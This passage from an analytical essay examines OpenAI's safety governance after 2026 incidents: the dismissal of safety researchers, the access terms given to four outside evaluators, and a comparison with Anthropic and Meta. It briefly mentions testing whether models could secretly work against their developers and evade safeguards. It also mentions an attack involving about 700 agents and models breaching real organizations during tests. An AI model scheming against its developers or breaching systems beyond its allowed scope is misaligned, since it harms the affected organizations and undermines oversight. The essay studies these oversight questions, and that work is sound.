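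The dispute is relevant to the Foundation for two reasons. First, Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers said they had dealt with outside organizations "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If so, some directors knew about the contacts and could check whether the company's explanation holds up. Second, the public reply came from the company's research leaders, not the committee. A state regulator in this position would face a complaint from inside its own firm about the treatment of people who report hazards, and a careful regulator would do its own investigation. The committee may have done that privately.

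The dismissals would matter even if OpenAI is right about them. The committee has no known staff of its own, so it will learn less if employees think they will lose their jobs for talking too freely. Many employees had concerns for the committee to hear about. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts* reported that, according to the letter, nearly 400 had signed a petition in July calling for an industry-wide slowdown.

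### The outside assessors

On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems. The company signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November, the same day California sued. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell well short of the promise.

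| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests after training | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
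| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs by studying the insides of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut.

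In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to thezvi, none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That task is close to the Safety and Security Committee's job.

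OpenAI's promise about the assessors supports the prediction that strictness follows outside scrutiny, because it came after the Hugging Face attack and after Anthropic had made a similar promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that OpenAI linked the agreements to a voluntary safety accord between AI companies and the White House. The assessors could also give the committee information that managers have not filtered if they can report to it directly, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether they can. Personal ties might help a little, since Paul Christiano, who now sits on the committee, founded the research centre where METR began as a project.

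### How other labs responded

Labs without an owner-regulator had similar incidents in 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. On 31 August it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors, but it has no financial interest in the company. It also has no known power to stop a release, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's committee. Managers seem to have made the decisions at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies responded in similar ways.

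Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through his shares, said in September that the company had also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns. A company whose controlling owner gains directly from its sales can evidently delay a model without a safety committee, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is not strong evidence that the Foundation's oversight works.

The comparison gives no clear sign that the Foundation makes OpenAI more lenient, either. OpenAI stopped training for at least as long as Anthropic appears to have, and it published outside investigations of its worst incident. But Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators before OpenAI did. If Anthropic's evaluators turn out to have much wider access than OpenAI's, that would modestly support the prediction.

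The incidents also differed in size. An attack by about 700 agents warranted a stronger response than breaches during a few badly configured tests, so OpenAI could have responded more strongly than Anthropic and still have been more lenient relative to the harm. The difference in size may also explain why California sued OpenAI over its agents but didn't sue Anthropic. With three companies and no two incidents alike, a researcher can't separate the effect of the owner from the effects of the harm, the publicity and the people in charge. Konisky and Teodoro needed records of thousands of plants to find a gap in fines between public and private violators.
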